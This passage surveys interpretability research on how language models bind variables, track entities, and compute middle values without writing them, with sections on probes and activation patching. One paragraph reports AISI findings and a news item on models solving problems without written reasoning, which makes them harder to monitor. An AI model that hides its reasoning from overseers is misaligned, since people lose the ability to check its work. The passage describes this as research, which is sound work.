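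Five more training runs with different random starting weights went through the same three phases. Leaving 10 per cent of the variable-number pairs out of the training data made almost no difference, so the model had not just memorised pairs such as m and 4.

### Where the value goes

Wu and colleagues used activation patching to follow the value through the network. In our program, they would change "m = 4" to "m = 9" and copy vectors from the run on this version into the original run, one position and layer at a time. If copying a vector changes the answer to 9, that vector carries the value. In the middle layers, the value moves from the 4 to the "m" in "p = m", then to the "p" in "k = p". It then moves to the "k" in the question and finally to the colon, where the model writes its answer. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model partly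 reuses the same operation.

The trace is incomplete for four-step chains, where the signal disappeared after the second assignment even though the model answered correctly. In this task the value passed along the chain is also the final answer, so these patches cannot distinguish an intermediate result from the final one. In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues found one set of directions in the residual stream that holds the number and another that holds the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions had the predicted effect in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87 per cent. The model therefore keeps a variable separate from its value, which is the first mark in the working definition.

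The model also did well on chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not in the first two lines. With only 12 layers, it can't have followed a 13-step chain at one step per layer. It may combine several steps at once, but it could also have guessed from the numbers in the program. If the programs had the usual 16 assignments, a 13-step chain would leave only three distractor lines, and so very few wrong numbers to choose from.

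### The shortcut stays

The trained model still uses the first-line shortcut. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two or more steps, the model copies the number directly to the colon in the second of its 12 layers, without passing it along the chain. Patching at that point continued to work in over 80 per cent of such programs for the rest of training. The general mechanism developed on top of the shortcut and overrides it when the answer is on another line.

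Wu and colleagues tested the model on programs with between 2 and 25 lines. When the answer was on line 2 or later, accuracy stayed high at every length. When it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, because the shortcut worked only near the length used in training. The model had a mechanism that could have solved these programs but didn't use it. Detecting both this general mechanism and the shortcut therefore requires testing answers on line 1 and on later lines. An experimenter who tested only first-line answers would conclude that the model had no general rule.

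Wu and colleagues also used probes at the end of each line to look for a complete table of variables inside the model. Probes at the best layer gave the right value for 31 per cent of the assigned variables and the whole table for 9 per cent of programs. They conclude that the model tracks only the relevant variables. But only the last line shows which variables are relevant, and in this kind of transformer, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the 4 has reached the line "k = p", the model has worked out k without using the last line. It seems to keep each value on the line that defines the variable, and a probe for the whole table in one place would miss that.

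A model can also use a variable's name to look up its type instead of its value. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a small circuit for programs in which a variable called "current" starts as either an empty set or an empty string. One attention head copies the name "current" onto the token that shows the type. When the program needs the variable again, a second head uses the name to find that token and retrieve the type. This is a rare example of a model tracking a variable's type, though in this task the variable always has the same name.

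### Labels that tie names to facts

Models face the same problem in ordinary language. If Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, a model must keep the two pairs apart to answer that Bob lives in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that language models give the two members of each pair a shared label, which they call a binding ID. Li and Webb later found this kind of label in their small networks.

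In their account, the model simply adds the label to the vector for the word:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here f_E(e) stands for the name e, f_A(a) for the country a, and the two b terms for label k. This is a simple kind of role-filler encoding. If this description is right, an experimenter can change which person the model places in which country by changing only the labels. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many texts, then added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. The table gives the percentage of questions that LLaMA-30B then answered correctly, judged by the original text.

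| Labels exchanged | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries only | 0 | 3 |
| Names only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

The last row is a good control because exchanging both sets of labels should leave each name with its own country. It did, so the edits were not just damaging the model. Random vectors also had almost no effect.

Feng and Steinhardt found such labels in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model, and labels from one task also worked in others. In one question-answering task, the model connected the two words directly instead of using labels.

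Moving the vectors to other positions in the text hardly changed the answers, so a label isn't just a token's position, but it does seem to reflect the order of the pairs. In 2024, Qin Dai and colleagues found that models encode this order and that editing it changes which facts the models link.

### Three ways to find the right pair

Order works less well for long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models combine it with two other methods. Their main experiment uses two texts about what people love and arranges the pairs so that each method gives a different answer.

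| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the last position's vector from the second text into the original, at the layer just before the model fetches its answer. If the vector encodes "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes the associated word, "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it holds a direct pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean the copy had no effect.

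An output of "pie" is ambiguous, because the vector might already contain the answer instead of a pointer to it. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed Ann's pie in the second text to cod, which the original text never mentions. The model would then output "cod" if the vector held the answer, but a pointer would have nothing to refer to. The model did not output "cod" when they patched the vector at the chosen layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. So the vector first holds a pointer and then the word it refers to. Few of the patching experiments on other tasks include such a control.

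Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and ran ten tasks on two of them. When the text contained 20 groups of words, position controlled the answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, position explained only about 20 per cent of Gemma-2-2B's answers. Many of the others came from neighbouring groups, which suggests that the model's information about position was imprecise there.

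The order of the words within a group determines which of the other two methods takes over. When the question asks for the last word, as in "What does Tim love?", the model mostly uses the associated word. When it asks for the first word, as in "Who loves tea?", the model mostly uses a pointer. This makes sense because the model processes "Tim" before "tea", so a search for "tea" in the vector at "Tim" would fail, but the vector at "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim". For the middle word of a group of three, models use both methods.

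Gur-Arieh and colleagues put the three methods into one formula, which gives a score to the candidate answer in group i:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the group that the position indicates (i_P), and it is wider in the middle of the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group, either the one that contains the associated word (i_L) or the one that the pointer leads to (i_R). After fitting, the formula predicted the patched model's average probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The exact position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.5 for giving every group the same probability. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, so it is a fairer baseline for the full formula.

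The balance also changes with the text around the pairs. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted up to 10,000 tokens of filler, the associated word had less influence, and information about position became very imprecise for the first half of the list. They suggest this may help explain why models overlook facts in the middle of long documents. Two later studies support the idea that models use several methods. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds that the vectors attention heads compare have separate directions for order and for the associated word. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that models trained only on text relied on position, while models also trained on images matched the content instead.

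Matching on the associated word is the closest of these to looking up a variable, because it doesn't depend on where the pair is in the list. Relying on an approximate position often gives the same answer, but it is a poor substitute for a rule.

### Putting things in boxes and taking them out

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used stories in which the facts change, unlike in a list of who loves what. People put objects into seven boxes, take them out and move them. Suppose Box 1 holds a peach and Box 0 an apple. Someone puts a watch into Box 1 and then moves the apple there. Box 1 now contains the peach, the watch and the apple.

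A model could update a record of every box after each sentence, or it could gather the relevant information only when it reaches the question. Tang and colleagues trained probes on the vectors of CodeLlama-13B at the last word before the answer. One set predicted which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the story, it was right less than 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question, and it was right almost 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Earlier contents of that box did not appear in earlier layers, although they should have if the model applied the changes one after another.

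The first result alone is weak evidence against a running record, because the record might be spread over many earlier tokens, as it seems to be in Wu and colleagues' programs. But Tang and colleagues also searched the sentences describing each change and could not read the boxes' current contents there. They conclude that the model gathers the facts in parallel once the question appears.

When a story says to remove the jar from Box 2, the model seems to attach a tag to the word "jar" that makes it a less likely answer. Erasing the tag at the word "jar" restored "jar" as an answer, while erasing the same information at the box number had no effect. The tag therefore applies to the jar whichever box it is in. The original stories can't show this because they contain only one object of each kind.

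Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict three kinds of failure. The table shows how often each model wrongly left out the object.

| Story | Question | CodeLlama-13B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 | 84 | 49 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | 56 | 27 |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. | Box 0 | 62 | 1 |

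The first story is a little unfair because it contains an impossible request, and a person might assume that the speaker had confused the boxes. The second story doesn't have this problem. Erasing the tag corrected about three-quarters of both models' failures on the second story, but only 24 per cent of CodeLlama's failures on the third, where the order of events also matters. The larger model almost never failed on the third story, so it must take some account of order.

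Few interpretability studies use an internal mechanism to predict new mistakes and then find them. Here the mechanism explains the right answers on the original stories and the wrong answers on the new ones. It also shows that these models don't carry out "remove" as a typed symbolic step, which should take an object and a box, because the box has little effect on the result.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

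Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a single swap. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Someone swaps the contents of R and S, and the question is what Box R contains. The model could rewrite its record of both boxes at the swap. Or it could leave the original pairs alone and redirect the search when the question comes. If the three pairs have the labels 0, 1 and 2, redirecting the search means replacing each label as follows:

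$$\rho(0) = 1, \qquad \rho(1) = 0, \qquad \rho(2) = 2$$

Box R has label 0, which becomes 1, and label 1 leads to the sock.

The experiments favour the second account. In Gemma 2 9B, information about the sock went straight from its first mention to the answer, while information about the boxes passed through the sentence about the swap. If the model had rewritten its record, we would expect information about the sock to appear with Box R after the swap.

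Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads responsible. With only 38 of its 672 heads working normally, the model still got 89 per cent of the questions right, compared with 100 per cent for the full model and 34 per cent for random sets of 38 heads. One group of heads seems to determine where in the story the model attends. When Oh and Demberg gave these heads the attention pattern from a story whose answer was in the first pair, the score for "rabbit", the first object in the original story, rose by 6.79. The score for "egg", the answer in the other story, rose by 0.26. The small rise for "egg" is unsurprising, because an attention pattern records only where a head attends and could hardly carry the word itself.

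They also tested whether these heads find the right pair by matching labels. In Gemma 2 9B, changing the label in the heads' queries switched the pair they attended to most in 47 per cent of cases, and changing it in the keys did so in 31 per cent. Changing both should restore the match, and the rate fell to 12 per cent, not far above the 6 per cent for a random vector. These results are convincing for that model. In Gemma 3 12B, however, changing the queries switched the pair in only 4 per cent of cases, fewer than a random vector did, and in two Llama models, changing both did not cancel the effect. The redirection may be common to all four models, but the evidence for label matching comes mainly from Gemma 2 9B.

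One swap is also a very small test, because a model could get it right by finding the other box named in the swap and reporting what that box held at the start. If S and T are then swapped, box T contains the rabbit, but this method would give the sock, which S held at the start. Oh and Demberg added a distractor swap in one experiment, but they list the restriction to a single relevant swap as a limitation.

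### Does gathering facts count as updating a state?

A bank can update a customer's balance after every payment, or it can keep a list of payments and add them up when the customer asks. Both procedures are exact and give the right balance. The working definition doesn't require steps to happen at a particular time, so a model that combines the facts only when it reaches the question may still carry out symbolic operations. It must combine them correctly for any boxes and objects and any number of changes.

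Some transformers can do this without going through the changes one at a time. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models appear to combine neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on:

$$a_0 a_1 a_2 a_3 = (a_0 a_1)(a_2 a_3)$$

Each layer can double the number of rearrangements covered, so seven layers are enough for 100. For the two swaps above, the first combination would be a single rearrangement in which R receives what S had, S receives what T had, and T receives what R had. This intermediate value does not appear in any sentence, and the model can compute it without information about what is in the boxes.

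Here too, a shortcut and a more general method can coexist. Some of the models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then combined the rearrangements to find the correct one among those left. These models generally did worse on longer sequences. Li and colleagues caution that their patching and probing results are consistent with such methods but do not prove that the models use them. Training also required the models to give the arrangement after every step, which strongly favors keeping track of it. Tang and colleagues found nothing similar in their language models. They suspect that naming the objects in each sentence makes such methods unnecessary, because the model can pick the answer from words already in the text.

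Whether picking is enough depends on the kind of change. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four kinds, which in a program look like this:

- a variable receives a value once (x = 4);
- a later value replaces it (x = 4, then x = 2);
- the new value depends on the old one (x = x + 5);
- two variables exchange values.

For the first two kinds, one line contains the answer, and the model only has to find the latest line that sets x. For the other two, it has to combine many lines, often in the right order. Four models from autumn 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) did well on the first two kinds even in very long inputs, but fell to chance on the other two between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

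Models that are good at finding facts and bad at combining them would be expected to show this pattern. But rare slips could also produce it by adding up over thousands of updates, as they do over the carries in a long sum, whereas earlier mistakes no longer matter when a new value replaces the old one. Smaller pretrained models also did much better when the same updates appeared in a familiar benchmark's wording than when they appeared as edits to spreadsheet cells. A procedure that depended only on the operations would not show this difference.

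Gathering facts at the question can therefore be a symbolic procedure, and it probably is in Li and colleagues' models. For pretrained models reading ordinary stories, the evidence shows only that they find the right fact and redirect the search after a single swap.

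## Two-step problems whose middle value is never written

A model that combines facts only when it reaches the question may do so in separate steps or go straight to the answer. Suppose A = 1 + B and B = 3 + 2, and the question asks for A. A model that works in steps first finds that B is 5 and then that A is 6. Similarly, if the question asks for the capital of the country where Lyon is, the middle value is France and the answer is Paris. Neither 5 nor France appears in the question or the answer, so if the model answers without writing out any steps, researchers can look for these values only in its internal state.

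Both questions have shortcuts. Texts about Lyon often mention Paris, so a model could connect the two without using France, and there are few enough sums of three single digits for a model to memorise them all. To avoid the first shortcut, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids it by training models on invented facts. Those models failed to combine two invented facts without written steps, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

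Newer models can do much more without writing than earlier ones could, although *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that in a transformer, any long enough series of steps has to pass through the written chain of thought. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-step questions and 34 per cent of three-step ones with no written reasoning. One example asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (86, so radon).

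*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's pre-release tests of models, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. As models do more without written working, people can learn less from their text about how they reached an answer.

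### A middle result that surfaces inside the model

Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, looked for middle values in short sums such as "2 + 3 * 3 =". A model that multiplies first should form a 9 before it answers 11. They gave 8,547 sums to Llama 3.2-3B and kept the 4,401 it answered correctly. They then used the logit lens to read each layer's prediction and found the middle value in 2,799 of these sums (63.6 per cent), between layers 16 and 27.

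The strength of this result depends on what counts as surfacing. In the method section, a middle value counts if it is among the ten most likely tokens, but the results section describes it as the most likely one. Since most of the numbers involved are small, a middle value could be among the top ten by chance. It would be useful to compare how often the middle value surfaces with how often a number the model has no reason to compute does, such as the 5 from adding 2 and 3 first.

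Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained a linear probe, which predicts the middle value as a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's vector. It did well at nearly every layer after the first. But such a probe can do well even if the model hasn't computed the middle value. If the vector contains copies of a and b, a weighted sum of them gives a + b exactly. A weighted sum plus a constant can also approximate a × b. For numbers from 1 to 9, if all pairs are equally common, 5a + 5b − 25 accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in the product.

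To test whether the model represents which operation comes first, researchers exchanged parts of the vectors for "+" and "*". In "3 + 4 * 5 =", they tried to change the answer from 23 to 35, the result of working from left to right. They succeeded with several problems. But they chose which parts to exchange by how much each one raised the score of the wrong answer, so the search could have found parts that raise the score of "35" for reasons unrelated to the order of operations.

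### Sub-answers that appear during the writing

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied when a model computes the middle value if it does write out its steps. Their problems look like the one about A and B. The model copies the equations, writes "B = 5", and then works out A. The researchers trained a separate probe for every layer and token position, and counted a value as computed once a probe could predict it with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

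In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes' accuracy before the written steps began was at most 50.5 per cent for B and 17.9 per cent for A. Both accuracies rose to nearly 100 per cent as the model wrote the steps. Eight other models showed the same pattern. Activation patching gave consistent results. Replacing the model's state in the question hardly affected the final answer, but replacing it in the latest relevant written step did affect it. Kudo and colleagues conclude that models compute each sub-answer as they write rather than beforehand.

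Several of the models have almost the same score for A, about 17.8 per cent, which is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common answer. The score for B, 50.5 per cent, is far above that but below the 90 per cent threshold, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal here. Either the model had partly worked out B, or the probe was guessing it from the 3 and the 2.

When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer directly, it got 77.8 per cent of the problems right, but no probe reached the threshold for either value. Kudo and colleagues suggest that a value the model can't work out is missing from its state. That would explain the problems it got wrong, but not how it solved the others.

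### Why a probe can mislead in both directions

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows that a probe can fail to find even a digit copied directly from the question. The experiment used sets of ten prompts that differ only in one digit. For example, a question might give a child anywhere from 30 to 39 blocks, with one version for each number. Any difference between the model's states at the end of these ten prompts must come from that digit.

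A standard probe classifies one prompt at a time. The minimal-pair probe is the same classifier, but Shalev Merin first subtracts the average state of the ten versions, which removes everything they have in common. The table shows how often each probe identified the digit at the last token before the answer; guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The last column gives the best result for a standard type of probe trained on about 5,000 questions for the smaller model of each family and about 45,000 for the larger one.

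| Model | Minimal-pair probe (%) | Standard probe (%) | With many more questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 92–97 | 15–23 | 36 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 79 on average | 14–17 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88 on average | 12–14 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85 on average | 13–27 | 52 |

The state encodes the digit, but changing the digit moves the state only slightly, and switching to a different question moves it much further in the same directions. A standard probe can't separate these two effects, though it works very well when prompts differ only in their numbers, as in "What is 247 plus 580?" The minimal-pair probe has an easier task because it uses all ten versions of a prompt, so it can show that a digit is present but can't read it from a single new prompt.

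A failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent, and a successful one is weak evidence that the model computed it. Probes can also recover details that are irrelevant to the problem. When Shalev Merin added a sentence about a nearby park with 43 red benches, the minimal-pair probe in Ouro-1.4B identified both the number of benches and their colour almost perfectly. If copies of everything in the question reach the last token, a probe for B may be deriving it from the 3 and the 2 rather than detecting a value the model computed.

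### Five questions about a middle value

Shalev Merin's remedy is to ask five questions about any candidate value, such as 5 in the problem where A = 1 + B and B = 3 + 2.

1. Is it more than copies? A probe can guess 5 fairly often from separate copies of the 3 and the 2. Shalev Merin therefore trains the same probe on a plain record of the digits and subtracts its score. Anything left over means that the model has combined the two digits somehow.
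2. Does it follow the operation? In a twin problem, B = 3 − 2 = 1. A model that computes B should represent the sum more strongly than the difference in the first problem, and the difference more strongly in the second. A model that just mixes the digits has no reason to switch.
3. Is it more than mixing? Shalev Merin created 420 sets of artificial states that contained copies of the digits and a random mixture of them, but no sum. A real model has to follow the operation more closely than any of these.
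4. Does it rank first? The 5 competes with other combinations of the same digits, such as 1 + 3. This comparison is only descriptive, because models that represent numbers on circles make some combinations easier to read than others.
5. Is it used? The experimenter replaces the part of the state that represents 5 with the same part from a problem where B = 3 + 1 = 4. If the model uses that value, its answer should change from 6 to 5. The replacement has to leave out any copy of the new 1, because a model that received the copy could add 3 and 1 itself and get the same answer.

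The second question needs a score. After removing the effect of the copies, Shalev Merin measures how much of the remaining variation in the states the sum explains, and how much the difference explains. Call these shares S and D, with a plus or minus sign for the type of problem. Then

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_+ - D_+) + (D_- - S_-)\big], \qquad N = \tfrac{1}{2}(S_+ + D_-)$$

If a model always favoured sums by the same amount, the first bracket would rise and the second would fall equally, leaving I unchanged. N is the average share of the value that the problem needs. A pass requires both brackets to be positive and I/N to be at least 0.30. The highest I/N in the artificial states was 0.19.

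Under this scheme, a value is present if some method can recover it from the state, which may be possible even when the state holds only copies of the inputs. It counts as computed if it passes the first three tests. It counts as used if replacing it also changes the answer as predicted, at least 10 percentage points more often than replacing a random part of the state. If the difference is below 2 points, the value counts as not used there, and results between 2 and 10 points are unclear.

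### Trying the tests on known cases

Tests this strict might never find anything, so Shalev Merin tried them on cases where the answer was already clear. When Qwen2.5-7B writes "B = 5" and then works out A, its internal state must contain the value of B just before writing it. Replacing that value with the one from another problem made the model write the other problem's value in 61 per cent of cases, while replacing a random part of the state never did. Replacing B at the written digit changed A, four tokens later, in 81 per cent of cases. These cases are easy because B is either the next token or the current one.

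The first version of the operation test, which compared how accurately probes could read the sum and the difference, failed to detect B one token before the model wrote it. Probes could read even random functions of the two digits there with at least 99 per cent accuracy, so the test could not distinguish the sum from other functions. Shalev Merin switched to comparing shares of variation, fixed the threshold and then tried the new version on fresh cases. It passed in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Mistral was a late replacement for a smaller Qwen model, which had solved 78 per cent of the problems when the rule required 80. Changing a test after it fails is reasonable if the new version must then pass on different data, as this one did.

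For a harder check, Shalev Merin trained five small transformers on a task with a middle value that they never wrote but needed eight tokens later. The replacement test detected this value in all five and gave no false positives in five other networks that didn't need it. All five also passed the operation test, but they passed it even at positions where they didn't use the value, and one of 270 new sets of artificial states passed too. Passing the operation test therefore doesn't show that a model uses the value at that position.

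### France on the way to Paris

The clearest result for a middle value that a pretrained model never writes comes from two-step recall. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", using 1,038 cities in 25 countries. All were cities for which the model could identify the country and gave the right capital.

Suppose the prompt is about Lyon and the experimenter replaces the part of the state that represents the country with the same part from a prompt about Osaka. If the model uses the country, it should answer Tokyo. When Shalev Merin replaced this part at the city's name, the answer changed to the other country's capital in 79 per cent of cases. Replacing the whole state there changed it in 85 per cent, so the part that represents the country accounts for nearly all of the effect. Replacing a random part, or the part that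 represents the words of the city's name, had no effect.

A simple classifier could identify the country from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt 92 to 100 per cent of the time from layer 12 onwards. But replacing the representation of the country there changed nothing, and neither did replacing the whole internal state up to layer 20. A researcher who relied on the classifier alone would have concluded that the model stored the country at the last token for later use.

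The replaced part might represent "Tokyo" rather than "Japan". Every country has one capital, so either would have the same effect. To tell them apart, an experimenter could copy the part into a question about the country's currency and check whether the answer becomes the yen. Feucht and colleagues used this kind of transfer to show that Llama's total represented a number and not a month.

### Looped models and hidden chains of thought

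Some models are designed to take more steps before they answer. Ouro-1.4B is a looped model, which runs the same layers up to four times. Answering GSM8K problems directly, it got 6.5 per cent right after one loop and 23 per cent after four. Almost all of the gain came with the second loop, which also improved its scores on tests without arithmetic, so the gain may not reflect a hidden chain of thought.

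Shalev Merin therefore looked for a middle value. In one problem, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, so the middle value is 60 and the answer is 47. In twin problems, someone takes stickers from her in the first step instead. The tests used last digits, at the point where the model has the 4 of 47 and is about to write the 7.

When the problem needed a sum, the sum explained 0.6 per cent of the remaining variation and the difference explained 0.4 per cent. When the problem needed a difference, the sum explained 0.1 per cent and the difference 0.8 per cent. I is therefore 0.45 and N is 0.7, a ratio of about 0.64, so the value passes the operation test. But the signal is tiny, and after allowing for carrying and borrowing, the sum's lead in problems that needed a sum fell to 0.1 percentage points.

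The result has another possible explanation. The middle value is the answer plus the last number, 47 + 13 = 60. A state that combined the 7 the model was about to write with a copy of the 3 from 13 would give the correct last digit, 0, even if the model had never computed 60. No probe can distinguish between these two explanations.

Replacing the middle value during the first three loops changed the written digit as predicted in about 4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent for replacing a random part and 91 per cent for replacing the answer itself. Under the protocol, this result counts as unclear. Shalev Merin also did not find a running total at the end of the sentence about the second number. Replacing the whole state there had almost no effect on the answer, whereas replacing the second number itself changed the answer in 91 per cent of cases.

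Two other designs, Coconut and CODI, replace written reasoning with a short series of vectors that the model feeds back to itself. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set six such vectors to zero, one at a time. On GSM8K, this changed 10 to 20 per cent or more of the answers for several models, and some vectors mattered much more than others. Their influence often skipped steps, while in written reasoning each step mostly affected the next. The third vector therefore may not hold the third step of a solution.

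Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, are more confident. They could largely recover a model's states during written reasoning from its hidden vectors, and call the vectors faithful, compressed versions of the reasoning steps. Their own experiments don't support this well. Removing all the hidden vectors changed only 10.7 per cent of answers. Replacing them with vectors from another problem changed 2.5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent when they did the same with written reasoning. As with the country at the last token, a readable value may have little effect on the answer. (They did find small edits to an early vector that changed over 20 per cent of answers, but they chose those edits to push the model towards a particular answer.)

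### Looking again for an early sub-answer

Shalev Merin also retested the claim that models compute sub-answers only as they write, using the same kind of problem in Qwen2.5-7B. The standard probe decoded B with 64 per cent accuracy before the model wrote any steps, somewhat better than in the original study. It decoded the first number in B's equation with only 59 per cent accuracy at the last token of the question, although minimal pairs showed that the number was there. A 90 per cent threshold would therefore miss a number the model had just been given.

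Some of the weaker tests suggested that the model had the value of B early. It had combined the two digits to a greater extent than copying would explain. In a format where the model wrote only "B = 5, A = 6", replacing B's part of the state at the end of B's equation changed the written B in 30 per cent of cases. But when Shalev Merin removed the copied digit from the replacement, the rate fell to 2 per cent, and replacing the copied digit alone changed the written B in 96 per cent of cases. The operation test gave unclear results everywhere, so with written steps the protocol could not establish whether the model had B before writing it.

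It gave a better answer when the model wrote no steps. Shalev Merin paired problems that have the same answer but different middle values, such as these:

- A = 1 + B and B = 3 + 2, so B is 5 and A is 6.
- A = 2 + B and B = 3 + 1, so B is 4 and A is 6.

If the model carries B forward as a separate value, copying it from the second problem into the first should give 1 + 4 = 5, which is not the answer to either problem. Shalev Merin replaced the whole state, at every layer, at all five tokens between B's equation and the token just before the answer, to avoid having to find the part that represents B. Shalev Merin also used a second set of pairs with different answers to check whether those tokens carried the finished answer instead.

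| What the experimenter replaced | Same answer (%) | Different answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The digit that differs in B's equation | 88–90 | nearly 100 |
| All five tokens after the equation | 0.2–0.3 | 8 |

The numbers are how often the answer changed as predicted. In the first row, the model used the new digit when it received one, which confirms that the method works. The second row shows that the model doesn't carry B forward by itself through those tokens. The 8 per cent is harder to interpret because most of it came from the "=" just before the answer, which might weakly hold the answer or some combination of the inputs.

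These results fit Kudo and colleagues' conclusion, though their probes could not have established it. The model kept reading the digits from their original positions until about layer 23 of 28, then produced the answer soon after. Shalev Merin leaves open whether it adds in two quick steps at the end or looks up the answer from all three digits at once. The same model has the country available at the position of the city's name by about layer 8, so whether a model forms a middle value can depend on the task. We can't infer much from either result about how GPT-6 Astra solves a 40-minute problem, which is far too long to look up from a table.

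## Replacing a model's representation with a symbolic equation

Most of the experiments so far test for one value at a time, such as a country or a carry. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) wrote an equation for a model's entire internal vector. They replaced the vector with the equation's output and checked whether the model still answered correctly. The equation describes a sentence or a sum as a set of items, each in its own position, so it works only if the model's vectors have roughly that structure.

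### Why order is hard to store in a vector

The simplest way to encode a sentence is to add the vectors for its words. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), and we ignore the verb. Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both come to (4, 3). Adding a vector for each position doesn't help, because cats + subject + dogs + object is the same total whichever animal does the chasing. The labels that Feng and Steinhardt found avoid this problem because each word keeps its own vector. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A network has to represent which item goes with which position, as well as which items and positions there are. Griffiths and colleagues point out that it would be odd for a person to understand one of these sentences but not the other.

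Smolensky's solution was to multiply. In a tensor product representation, the items are called fillers and the positions are called roles. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). "Cats chase dogs" then becomes

$$\text{cats} \otimes \text{subject} + \text{dogs} \otimes \text{object} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

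"Dogs chase cats" gives a different grid, with 4 and 2 in the top row and 3 and −1 in the bottom row.

A further multiplication, called unbinding, recovers the filler. Multiplying the first grid by (½, ½) cancels the object and leaves the subject. The top row gives 4 × ½ − 2 × ½ = 1 and the bottom row gives 3 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2, so the subject is (1, 2), or "cats". The same multiplication recovers any subject. Unbinding is exact as long as no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

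A real model's vector won't look like a neat grid, so McCoy and colleagues add two more terms:

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Each f is a filler and each r is its role. W mixes the numbers in the grid into a vector of the size the model uses, and b is a fixed offset.

### Reversing a list

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. Their first example is a small recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. The network's encoder compresses the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the network, and all ten reversed every test list correctly.

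To fit the equation, they first choose a set of roles. They then train the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring the equation's output as close as possible to the encoder's vectors. Finally, they discard the encoder, give the decoder the equation's output for new lists without training it further, and count how often it writes the whole reversed list correctly.

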